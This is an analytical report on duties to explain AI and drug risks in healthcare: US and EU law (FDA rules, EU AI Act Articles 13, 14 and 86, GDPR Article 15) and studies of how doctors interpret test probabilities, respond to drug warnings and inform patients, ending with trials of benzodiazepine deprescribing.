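General-purpose chatbots are in a different position, because whether a product is legally a device depends on its intended use. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, describes a health feature from a major AI company that reads users' medical records and answers questions about their symptoms. The company says the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, and that the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI.

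The FDA asked for public comments on generative AI devices in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposed grading risk by how strongly the software directs its user and how serious a wrong output would be. The FDA did not settle which products count as devices. For now, a company that builds a specialized treatment tool for patients may have to satisfy the FDA when one whose general chatbot answers the same question does not.

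US law gives some affected people a right to a direct explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected loan applicant to the lender's specific reasons, whether or not the lender used AI. European law covers a wider range of decisions.

### European duties to organizations and individuals

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for the people who operate a system and the people it affects. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organization using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions that come with a system must cover its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, among other things.

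Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. A doctor can normally ignore a recommendation, but a junior bank employee may not have the authority to, so it makes sense for a law that covers both to explicitly require the power to override.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organization that made it. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, it has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

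This could help someone like Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had outdated figures. But the bank might name her debt-to-income ratio as the main element without giving the number that would reveal the mistake.

Article 86 does less for patients. It covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes some used for hiring, credit and emergency patient triage. A diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't apply to it. For most clinical AI, the Act's explanations go to the hospital and its staff, and European patients have to rely on their doctors or on other laws for an explanation.

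One of those laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had found CK's finances inadequate.

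The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could disclose only the counterfactuals that suit it, a practice known as explanation hacking. The duty to explain the principles "actually applied" should limit this, but someone in CK's position would find it hard to tell whether the company had complied.

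Companies can also object that the details are trade secrets, but the Court held that they can't decide for themselves whether to withhold them. A company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The Court also rejected national rules that would generally deny access when it would reveal a trade secret.

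The court or authority acts as an expert intermediary in such a dispute, and unlike a loan officer, it doesn't work for the company. But its task is to decide what to disclose. It doesn't have to check whether the credit assessment was right, so CK would still have to find and challenge any error.

The GDPR right is limited mainly to decisions that software makes on its own. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read this broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a bank whose staff genuinely reconsider each case may still fall outside the rule and owe the applicant no explanation under it. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 applies even when a human takes part in the decision.

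### Which AI Act duties apply now

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few weeks before the deadline. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and official guidelines that companies need are still unfinished.

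Article 86's start date is less clear. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not appear to postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right yet, and that is probably the stronger argument.

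One transparency duty that does apply is that chatbot developers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This disclosure might make a patient more careful, but it doesn't tell her why the chatbot gave an answer or how much to trust it.

### When no clinician is involved

US courts have begun to consider what chatbot companies owe their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had been using the company's chatbot, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the case to proceed and held that a chatbot can be a product for claims of defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it offers some guidance but is far from established law.

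If a chatbot is a product, its developer may also have to warn users about its dangers. Lanphear, who writes for defense lawyers, expects plaintiffs to argue that a disclaimer about diagnosis is inadequate when the product's design invites people to use it for diagnosis. He thinks the developer's best defense may be to dispute causation, because the user may already have been ill, consulted other sources or failed to see a doctor.

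Utah's Doctronic pilot doesn't fit neatly into either arrangement. The state has agreed to relax some of its usual rules for the company, and the pilot covers prescription renewals for certain non-controlled drugs. Etkin and Joralemon treat it as a separate case because it raises questions about medical licensing and whether a company may practice medicine. Once doctors stop reviewing each renewal, it is hard to say who the learned intermediary would be.

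AI advice given directly to patients may also create duties for doctors who never saw it. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law could come to require physicians to ask whether a patient has used a chatbot for advice about symptoms or medicines. Doctors already have to ask what a patient is taking, but the answer may not reveal a drug she stopped on a chatbot's advice or one she is thinking of starting. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking takes little effort and gives an expert a chance to check the advice, but it doesn't help patients who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get to a doctor.

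### When to tell patients that AI was used

Doctors and hospitals also have to decide whether to tell patients about AI that works in the background. Some US states have passed laws on this. California, for instance, requires health facilities to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

Human review plays a similar role in Mello and colleagues' framework. A hospital would ask for consent if the risk of physical harm and the patient's ability to act on the information were both high, notify patients if only one was, and do neither if both were low. A human reviewer who was likely to catch errors would lower the risk. They would still tell patients about AI-drafted emails, because a patient who knows may question something odd. Similarly, a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might check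 it and alert the next nurse to any mistakes.

*Consent All the Way Down*, a critique of the framework, objects that it relies on reviewers who, as Mello and colleagues admit, may be overstretched, biased toward the software or unfamiliar with its weaknesses. It also argues that it is contradictory to say patients are too overloaded to hear about every AI tool while expecting them to catch errors. Hospitals may also be unable to assess the risks. In a 2025 survey, only 8% of healthcare organizations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

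The objection about overload is not very convincing. A patient who couldn't absorb notices about thirty tools might still benefit from a notice on an email she is about to act on. The daughter can notice that a nursing summary omits her mother's penicillin allergy without knowing what a good summary contains. The objection about reviewers is stronger, because a hospital that overestimates its staff will tell patients nothing about the tools whose errors the staff are most likely to miss.

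Disclosure also has a drawback. Mello and colleagues cite evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' messages, but rated them significantly lower once they knew AI was involved. *Consent All the Way Down* accepts that this drawback is real, but doubts that findings about messages justify not telling patients about other AI tools. It would prefer a competent intermediary to evaluate AI systems on patients' behalf, though it concedes that healthcare doesn't yet have one.

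The table compares the main legal rules, including those not yet in force.

| Law | Recipient | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary doctrine (US) | Prescribing clinician | Risks of a drug or device | Help the clinician choose treatment and inform the patient |
| Decision-support exemption (US) | Health professional | Method, data, evidence and patient details | Allow independent review of a recommendation |
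| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Organization using the system | Accuracy, limits, risks and instructions | Proper interpretation and use |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | People overseeing the system | Information and controls needed to override or stop it | Prevent or reduce harm |
| AI Act, Article 86 (start date unclear in practice) | Affected person | AI system's role and main elements of the decision | Understand and challenge the decision |
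| AI Act, chatbot notice (in force) | Person using the chatbot | The fact that it is an AI system | Avoid mistaking it for a human |
| GDPR, Article 15 (in force) | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles applied to their data | Understand and contest the decision |
| GDPR, trade-secret disputes (in force) | Court or data protection authority | Information the company wants to withhold | Decide how much the affected person may see |

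## What doctors understand of risk information and what they pass on

Much of the law on drugs and medical AI relies on a professional to understand the explanation, act on it and tell the patient what she needs to know. AI systems are too new for there to be much evidence of how well professionals do this with them, but doctors have been reading test results and drug warnings for decades. Researchers have quizzed them on what a positive test means, counted prescriptions before and after regulators issued warnings, and recorded them telling patients about new drugs.

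Different doctors took part in each kind of study, so it would be a mistake to multiply the results into one success rate for the whole expert route.

### What a positive test means

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 US primary-care practitioners, mostly doctors, short descriptions of four ordinary patients. The practitioners estimated each patient's chance of having a particular disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Physicians on the research team worked out the correct ranges from published evidence. The practitioners' median estimates were far too high:

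| Patient and disease | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: estimate | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker of 35 with fever and a cough: pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Woman of 45 with no symptoms: breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Woman of 43 with unusual chest pain: poor blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
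| Man of 65 with smelly urine but no pain: urinary infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Many practitioners said they would act on these estimates. After a positive urine culture, 71% would give the man antibiotics, and after a positive stress test, 78% would treat the woman with chest pain for heart disease. A doctor may reasonably treat a disease she thinks unlikely if missing it would be worse than treating it needlessly. But she can't weigh those two mistakes properly if her estimate is six times too high.

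Most of the error in practitioners' estimates was present before the test. Morgan and colleagues calculated how much each practitioner let a result change the odds of disease. After a positive urine culture, the median practitioner correctly raised the odds ninefold, but the final estimate was still far too high because practitioners had started from 20% when the true figure was 1% at most. With mammograms, they also misjudged the test itself. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three-quarters, but the median practitioner didn't lower them at all.

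One question named no disease and supplied all the numbers. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects everyone who has it (a sensitivity of 100%) and clears 95% of the people who don't (a specificity of 95%). If someone tests positive, what is the chance they have it?

The easiest way to answer is to imagine testing 1,000 people. The one person who is ill tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is about 50. That makes 51 positive results, only one of them from a person with the disease:

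1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

The median answer was 95%, and at least three-quarters of the practitioners answered 95% or higher. They seem to have mistaken the share of healthy people who test negative for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. When asked how likely the disease was after a negative result, the practitioners gave a median answer of 5%. The correct answer is zero, because this test never misses a case.

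Inexperience does not seem to explain these answers. Just over half of the sample (52%) were residents, meaning doctors still in specialist training, but the 202 fully trained physicians also gave a median answer of 95%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues put the same question to 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who had practiced for 17 years on average, and their median answer was also 95% (*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 2024).

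The Istanbul physicians also overestimated the chance of disease in all six clinical cases. After a positive smear test, for example, their median estimate for cervical cancer was 50%, while the study gave the correct figure as 0.14%. Some of the study's figures are doubtful. For a patient with Covid symptoms and a negative PCR test, Ataç and colleagues put the chance of infection at 0.04%. That could be right only if the test missed fewer than one infection in a thousand, but real swab tests missed many more. The question about the imaginary disease doesn't have this problem.

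These results only partly undermine the courts' belief that doctors understand drug risks. A doctor who gets the test question wrong may still know that Paxlovid is dangerous with verapamil, and the courts mostly had in mind knowing that a danger exists, not how likely it is. But AI systems often supply probabilities. If the instructions for a cancer-detection program give its specificity as 95%, a doctor can easily conclude that a flagged patient almost certainly has cancer. Neither study tested patients, so the results don't suggest that patients would do better with the same figures.

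### Confidence, format and training

A doctor who knows that she is bad at probabilities can look up the answer or ask a colleague. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, measured whether French-speaking doctors and medical students knew when they were wrong. In one exercise, 681 people estimated the chance that a patient with a positive Covid test was infected. The correct answer was 26%, and answers within five percentage points counted as right. Only 15% of the participants got it right, but median confidence was 80 out of 100.

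More than a third of participants answered about 90%, which was the test's sensitivity. Most participants could identify the correct definition of sensitivity, so knowing the term was not enough to use it properly. About a tenth had more training in mathematics or research, and they did no better than the others.

Results were somewhat more encouraging in two other exercises, on vaccine efficacy and statistical significance. Participants' median confidence was 88 when they were right and 67 when they were wrong, so lower confidence gave some indication of error. But 67 is still high for wrong answers, and may not be low enough to make a busy doctor stop and check. The participants were also online volunteers, more than half of them students.

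Using whole numbers instead of percentages helped a little. Lakhlifi and colleagues randomly gave participants either whole numbers, such as "36 out of 40 patients who have the disease received a positive test result", or percentages. Of those given whole numbers, 21% answered correctly, compared with 9% of those given percentages. Graphs may work better. Ataç and colleagues cite an experiment in which 8% of clinicians' estimates were right when the clinicians got the sensitivity and specificity, and 73% when they got a graph.

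Software could also do the calculation and show the doctor "2%". This seems better than relying on her to do it in her head, but someone still has to tell the software how common the disease is among the patients being tested. A disease that affects one person in 1,000 in a screening program may affect one in ten at a specialist clinic, where the same positive result would mean a 69% chance of disease.

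Training improves doctors' grasp of statistics in the short term. In *Evaluation of statistical illiteracy in Latin American clinicians* (2022), Soto-Mota, Carrillo Maravilla and colleagues gave residents at a hospital in Mexico City ten weekly one-hour lessons in medical statistics. The residents' median score on a ten-point test rose from 3.8 before the course to 8.3 immediately after it, then fell to 7.7 after one month and 6.1 after two.

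It isn't clear how much the residents forgot, because Soto-Mota and colleagues used the same questions in every test except the last, which used new cases. Some of the early improvement may have come from remembering the questions. Only 16 of the 42 residents took all four tests, and there was no comparison group. A 90-minute session in Germany also produced a large improvement, from about 50% to 90% for most participants, but the researchers didn't check how long it lasted. A hospital that relies on its doctors to interpret an AI system's probabilities should probably plan on refresher courses.

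### Whether doctors act on warnings

Doctors don't always need to calculate a risk to act on it, because a regulator can weigh it for them and tell them which patients shouldn't have a drug. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) pooled 40 studies of 25 British drug warnings. Prescribing fell by an average of 34% in the year after the regulator restricted what a drug could be used for, compared with 11% when it only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. Delivery also seemed to matter. Prescribing fell by an average of 47% after letters sent directly to health professionals and 13% after articles in drug bulletins.

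Two warnings about antipsychotics in Scotland show what may lie behind these averages. Doctors often prescribe antipsychotics to calm people with dementia, although the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) tracked prescribing to older people with dementia at 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011.

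In March 2004 the British regulator sent every prescriber an urgent letter about two of the drugs, risperidone and olanzapine. It said doctors should not use them for the behavioral symptoms of dementia and should review patients already taking them. The share of dementia patients on any antipsychotic had been rising by 0.6 percentage points a quarter before the letter. It fell by 5.9 points immediately afterward and then stayed roughly level.

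In March 2009 the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics, this time in a bulletin with a limited circulation that asked doctors to consider the risks carefully before treating a patient. The share of patients on an antipsychotic did not fall immediately, but it declined from 18.4% to 13.5% over the next two years.

In both cases doctors did roughly what the regulator had asked. After the 2004 letter, which called for a review of existing patients, more patients came off antipsychotics. After the 2009 bulletin, which was about decisions to start treatment, doctors started fewer patients on the drugs but did not take more patients off them. The regulator changed the wording and the method of delivery at the same time, so it's impossible to say which made the difference. Other guidance on antipsychotics also came out around 2009.

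The wording probably mattered. A doctor who hears only that a drug raises the risk of stroke has to work out how large the risk is, which of her patients it applies to and whether the alternatives are safer. Then she has to remember her conclusion when one of those patients comes in, perhaps weeks later. If the regulator tells her to review everyone with dementia who takes risperidone, her practice can list those patients the same day. But regulators presumably save firm instructions for more serious dangers, so the seriousness of the danger may explain some of the larger effect.

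### Smaller effects and unexpected ones

*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker effects. It analyzed warnings issued in Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States between 2009 and 2015, and compared prescribing after each warning with prescribing in a country that had not issued a similar one or in an earlier period. After 20 warnings that didn't concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8%. The fall was 11% for the five warnings that gave advice for an immediate prescribing decision and 4% for the other 15, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

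Morrow's average is probably the better guide to an ordinary warning. The studies in Weatherburn's review were mostly about a few types of drug, and researchers may have been keener to publish striking results. Morrow and colleagues used fixed criteria to choose warnings from regulators' records, and covered 19 classes of drug. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, also notes that better-designed studies tend to find smaller or mixed effects. For a major restriction, though, Weatherburn's 34% may be more realistic, because Morrow's sample included only one such restriction.

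Doctors may have heeded a warning even if prescribing falls only slightly. If a drug is dangerous for one patient in twenty, a fall of 5% could be exactly right. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* found that the same European action on a painkiller had different effects in four countries, and it points out that there is no agreed threshold for success. To judge how well doctors responded, researchers would need to know whether the right patients stopped getting the drug.

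Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, came closer to checking this. They used insurance records from the German state of Saxony to study first prescriptions for pneumonia, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. German doctors received three letters about two antibiotics of the same family:

- In February 2008, a letter warned of severe liver and skin reactions to moxifloxacin, but did not restrict its use.
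- In January 2009, another letter told doctors to use moxifloxacin tablets for these infections only when other antibiotics were unsuitable or, for sinusitis and bronchitis, had failed.
- In September 2012, a third letter placed the same restrictions on levofloxacin.

Moxifloxacin's share of pneumonia prescriptions fell from 29% in 2006–07 to 13% in 2009–10. The decline began in early 2008, even though that year's letter gave the least specific instructions. Georgi and colleagues detected no further change after the 2009 letter. By then the European regulator had already announced the restriction, and doctors willing to switch may already have done so. The 2012 letter on levofloxacin reduced patients' chance of getting the drug by 31% for pneumonia and 14% for sinusitis. A frightening side effect and a choice of other antibiotics can apparently be enough to change prescribing, even without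 specific instructions.

Some of the patients who would have received moxifloxacin got levofloxacin instead. Levofloxacin's share of pneumonia prescriptions rose from 11% to 16% after the 2008 letter, four years before doctors received the warning about that drug. In Scotland, haloperidol similarly replaced part of the use of the two other antipsychotics in the 2004 letter. Georgi and colleagues recommend that warnings include suitable alternatives, which seems sensible.

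Georgi and colleagues also looked at patients with abnormal heart rhythms. The 2009 and 2012 letters added abnormal rhythms to the drugs' known side effects, so doctors who matched the warning to their patients should have become especially reluctant to prescribe the drugs to this group. There was no significant sign of this. Judge Wisdom had justified sending warnings to doctors by appealing to their individualized judgment, but these doctors seem to have changed their prescribing habits in general. The evidence is weak because the diagnosis codes cover both harmless and dangerous rhythm problems, but it is still a more direct test of individualized judgment than counting all prescriptions.

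Warnings can also do harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration safety messages* reports that after FDA warnings, prescribing of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell in the US veterans' health system and fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The study concludes that this may have damaged public health, since smoking is so dangerous. In the seven studies in Weatherburn's review that measured health outcomes, the harms that regulators wanted to prevent fell by an average of 10%, but unintended harms rose by 7%. After the FDA recommended lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem, Morrow and colleagues found that American doctors switched to weaker pills, but patients received more of them, and the total amount dispensed rose by 18%.

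Making a drug harder to prescribe may be more reliable than issuing a warning. In the Spanish region of Valencia, doctors were prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid meant for cancer pain, to people with other kinds of pain. According to *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, a national warning had no clear benefit. Prescriptions fell steadily when the region added hurdles for doctors, then gradually rose again once it removed them.

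Doctors also have many warnings to remember. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They cite evidence that boxed warnings influence prescribing, but also that prescribers often don't follow them.

An AI system's explanation has an advantage over a letter because it can appear on the screen while the doctor is deciding and can refer to the specific patient. Experiments with clinicians who use AI are a better test of whether this helps than the drug evidence, which applies more directly to warnings about a system's known limits. "This model is less accurate in patients with kidney disease" resembles the "be aware" messages that had little effect in Britain. "Do not use this score for patients on dialysis; order a blood test instead" would probably have more effect. A hospital could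 go further and have the software withhold the score for those patients.

### What patients hear about a new drug

Prescribing records can't show what doctors tell patients. *Post-Visit Patient Understanding About Newly Prescribed Medications* (Ho, Campos and Tarn, 2021) compared recordings of doctors' visits with questionnaires patients filled in immediately afterward. The 81 patients, all aged 50 or over, had received 111 new drugs between them. Among other things, the questionnaire asked them to write down each drug's possible side effects.

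| | Patient said the drug had no side effects | Patient did not say this | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor mentioned side effects | 11 | 38 | 49 |
| Doctor did not mention them | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Total | 45 | 66 | 111 |

The doctors mentioned side effects for 49 of the 111 drugs. For 11 of those 49, the patient still wrote shortly afterward that there were none. That leaves 38 drugs, or 34% of the 111, for which the doctor mentioned side effects and the patient didn't deny that there were any. This is a lenient count, because it could include drugs for which the patient remembered the wrong side effect.

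It was worse when doctors said nothing about side effects. For 34 of those 62 drugs, the patient wrote that there were none, apparently taking silence as reassurance. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Ho and colleagues counted "N/A" as meaning no side effects, and some patients may have meant that nobody had told them. This misunderstanding matters for catching errors as well as for consent, because a patient who believes that her new drug has no side effects is less likely to connect it with her dizziness and call the doctor.

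Some doctors had described a side effect without calling it one. One told a patient taking Motrin, a common painkiller, to be careful not to affect the kidneys too much. Other doctors said a drug was "generally well tolerated" or had "virtually" no side effects. Many of the patients who reported no side effects had received several drugs in one visit, or had not responded when the doctor raised the subject.

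Patients were much better at reporting how to take their drugs. For more than 70% of the drugs, they correctly reported the dose, the number of pills, how often to take them and for how long, whether or not the doctor had mentioned it. This is probably because they were allowed to consult their prescriptions and any written information from the visit. Ho and colleagues suggest that doctors could leave such details to the paperwork and spend the time on side effects.

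The study was small and used recordings made at one academic medical center in 2009 and 2010. Four-fifths of the patients had at least some college education, and they scored highly on health literacy, so other patients might have understood less. They also completed the questionnaire before they reached the pharmacy, where US law requires pharmacists to offer advice on new prescriptions, so some may have learned about side effects there. Patients usually have no equivalent of the pharmacist to explain an AI recommendation, so a doctor's silence about it could matter more.

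Older recordings suggest that these doctors were not unusually quiet about side effects. *Physician Communication When Prescribing New Medications* (Tarn, Heritage and colleagues, 2006) analyzed 185 visits from 1999 in which doctors prescribed 243 new drugs. The doctors discussed side effects for 35% of the drugs, compared with 44% in the later recordings. The later figure may also overstate how often doctors usually discuss them, since about half of the doctors who took part had just been trained to tell patients more.

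### Training doctors to say more

*Intervention to Enhance Communication About Newly Prescribed Medications* (Tarn, Paterniti and colleagues, 2013) tested that training by randomly assigning about half of 27 doctors to a single one-hour session. The doctors practiced telling patients a drug's name, its purpose, how to take it, how long to take it and its possible side effects. Their patients got a one-page handout listing the same five topics.

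Tarn and colleagues then scored each new prescription out of five for how many of the topics came up during the visit. The trained doctors averaged 3.95 and the others 2.86, a large improvement for an hour of training. The trained doctors also discussed side effects more often, by at least 20 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 18 doctors prescribed a new drug during the study, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. The handouts may also have helped, although patients rarely raised the topics themselves.

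Students can improve even faster. In *A simulation-based module in pharmacology education reveals and addresses medical students’ deficits*, 38 medical students practiced explaining a new prescription to a simulated patient. All of them gave the drug's name and purpose, but only two mentioned side effects. After a short guided discussion with other students, 37 mentioned side effects in a second conversation, and the number who asked for the patient's consent rose from 14 to 29. The students could easily cover these points when someone had just reminded them, but this is weaker evidence of what they will do years later in a busy practice.

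### When saying less is good judgment

Doctors can reasonably defend leaving out some side effects. A drug can have dozens of them, and listing them all would take up the whole visit and make the important ones easy to miss. Some patients may also worry so much that they refuse a drug they need, or begin to notice symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. In *Frail elderly patients’ experiences of information on medication*, an interview study, some patients said it was easy to imagine symptoms after reading about side effects. The slides that Tarn, Paterniti and colleagues used to train doctors listed the fear of scaring patients as a myth, but cited only one paper, from 1982.

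Tarn, Wenger and colleagues (2015), in *Do physicians communicate the adverse effects of medications that older patients want to hear?*, provide some support for the doctors. They asked 100 primary-care doctors which side effects they usually mention when prescribing an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug. They also gave 178 people from senior centers a list of 28 side effects of such a drug and asked them to choose up to three to discuss with a doctor. Cough was listed by 89% of the doctors but chosen by only 4% of the patients. The patients most often chose kidney failure (37%) and chest pain (31%), both of which affect fewer than 1% of people who take the drug.

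The doctors' choice of cough is easy to defend, because it is a common side effect and a patient who knows about it can report it instead of putting up with it or quietly giving up the drug. The patients may still have been interested in cough, since they could pick only three items and understandably picked frightening ones. But this defense is incomplete, because more than 90% of the patients wanted a doctor to discuss side effects, and 67 of them wanted to hear about more than three, even if that left no time to discuss their own knee pain and cough.

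The doctors also differed a great deal from one another, giving 49 different combinations of side effects for the same type of drug. They were asked what they routinely said, so the differences must have come from the doctors and not from careful judgment about particular patients. What a patient hears about an ACE inhibitor may therefore depend largely on which doctor she sees.

Recordings can't show how much of the silence is good judgment, because they capture what a doctor says but not why she leaves something out. If doctors were choosing carefully, they should have been quiet mainly about drugs with minor side effects, or with patients who didn't want to know, but Ho and colleagues didn't break down their results that way. Training quickly changed what doctors and students said, which suggests that at least some of the silence is habit. The frail patients' complaints are also hard to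 explain as good judgment, since some said that doctors wouldn't discuss side effects even when the patients tried to ask.

A doctor can also leave out details without giving a false impression. In about ten seconds, she could tell the patient that a drug has other, rarer side effects, where to find the list, and which symptoms to call about. Similarly, when an AI recommends a drug, she could skip the model's technical details but still say that software suggested it and that the software doesn't take one of the patient's illnesses into account.

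## What happens when the affected person gets the information directly

Some of the best evidence on informing patients directly comes from attempts to get people off sleeping pills. Benzodiazepines, such as lorazepam, and similar sedatives can cause falls, confusion and dependence. Guidelines advise doctors to stop them, particularly in older people, but many doctors keep renewing the prescriptions. A patient who has taken one for ten years may be living with an expert's bad decision, and researchers can see from pharmacy records whether telling her so changes anything.

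*Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines* (Zeraatkar, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 49 randomized trials with more than 39,000 patients. The table gives its estimates for the educational interventions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show roughly how large or small the true effect could be.

| Who got the information | Extra patients who stopped, per 1,000 | Evidence |
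|---|---|---|
| Patients | 144 (61 to 246) | Nine trials, low certainty |
| Patients and doctors, through a pharmacist | 491 (234 to 928) | One trial, low certainty |
| Patients and doctors, through their health system | Probably few or none | One trial, moderate certainty |
| Doctors | Too uncertain to estimate | One trial, very low certainty |

Each row compares some patients with others who got usual care, not one approach with another. The patients, countries and materials also differed from row to row, so the results don't establish that informing patients works better than informing doctors, or that having a pharmacist inform both works best. "Low certainty" means that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.

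The row for doctors is nearly empty because most trials of educating doctors measured prescriptions or average doses, not how many patients stopped. Those trials found either no difference or a small reduction. The review therefore gives some reason to think that informing patients works, but very little evidence that it works better than informing doctors. One trial in the review compared a letter to patients with a consultation in which the doctor explained the same subject, and found no significant difference.

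### A brochure for patients

EMPOWER, the best-known of the patient trials, was run through 30 pharmacies around Montreal (Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues, 2014, *Reduction of Inappropriate Benzodiazepine Prescriptions Among Older Adults Through Direct Patient Education*). The 303 participants were 65 or older and had taken a benzodiazepine for about ten years on average. Patients at half of the pharmacies got a brochure in the mail straight away, and the others got it six months later.

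*An educational intervention to reduce the use of potentially inappropriate medications* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2013) describes the brochure. The cover named the patient's own drug under the title "You May Be At Risk". The inside pages began with four true-or-false questions about the drug, followed by the answers. The idea was that a patient who had just answered that her pill was safe would be bothered to learn otherwise and want to resolve the contradiction. The brochure then covered the risks, other ways to treat insomnia and anxiety, and the story of a woman who had weaned herself off the drug. The last page was a 21-week schedule with pictures of whole, half and quarter pills. The text was in large print, at a sixth-grade reading level.

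After six months, 27% of the patients who got the brochure had stopped taking benzodiazepines, compared with 5% of the others. Another 11% of the brochure group had cut their dose. This is a large effect for a brochure, because these drugs are hard to give up.

Tannenbaum and colleagues interviewed the 123 brochure recipients who completed the trial and found that 62% had talked to a doctor or pharmacist about stopping, including 29 of the 38 who succeeded. The brochure told patients to have this conversation, so EMPOWER is better evidence that informed patients can prompt an expert to reconsider than that they can manage without one.

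Of the 52 people who decided not to try stopping, 17 said that their doctor or pharmacist had discouraged them, which was the most common reason. Several patients reported that the doctor saw no sign of side effects. The doctors may have been stubborn, or they may have exercised good judgment about a particular patient. The trial doesn't show which, because nobody interviewed them. Not every patient who stopped should therefore be counted as a corrected error, nor every patient who continued as a missed one. Five of the 40 who stopped were taking a different sedating drug instead, which may not have been much of an improvement.

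EMPOWER is also limited as evidence about oversight because experts had already identified the risks of benzodiazepines, and the patients' job was to act on them. A geriatrician and a graduate student wrote the brochure from guidelines and a review of the evidence, and specialists in medicines for older people checked it. The AI equivalent would be a notice warning patients that a particular system gives bad advice to people with kidney disease. EMPOWER suggests that such a notice could do a lot of good, but it provides little evidence about whether patients would notice the bad advice without it.

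### Telling the prescriber too

The same team tried to address doctors' reluctance in its next trial, D-PRESCRIBE. Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues (2015) described the plan in *A consumer-targeted, pharmacist-led, educational intervention to reduce inappropriate medication use*. A pharmacist would give the patient a brochure like EMPOWER's and, two weeks later, fax the patient's doctor a "pharmaceutical opinion" that explained the drug's risks, cited the evidence and suggested safer alternatives. Pharmacists could rewrite the opinion or decide not to send it. Besides sedatives, the trial covered certain painkillers, older antihistamines and a type of diabetes drug.

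In D-PRESCRIBE, published in 2018, 43% of patients on sedatives in the intervention group had stopped after six months, compared with 9% of those who got usual care. That is about 340 more per 1,000. The review's figure of 491 comes from the same trial but is higher because Zeraatkar and colleagues applied the relative effect to a typical rate of stopping under usual care, which was higher than the rate in D-PRESCRIBE. Their estimate is very imprecise, since the upper end of its range, 928 extra patients per 1,000, would leave almost nobody still taking the drug.

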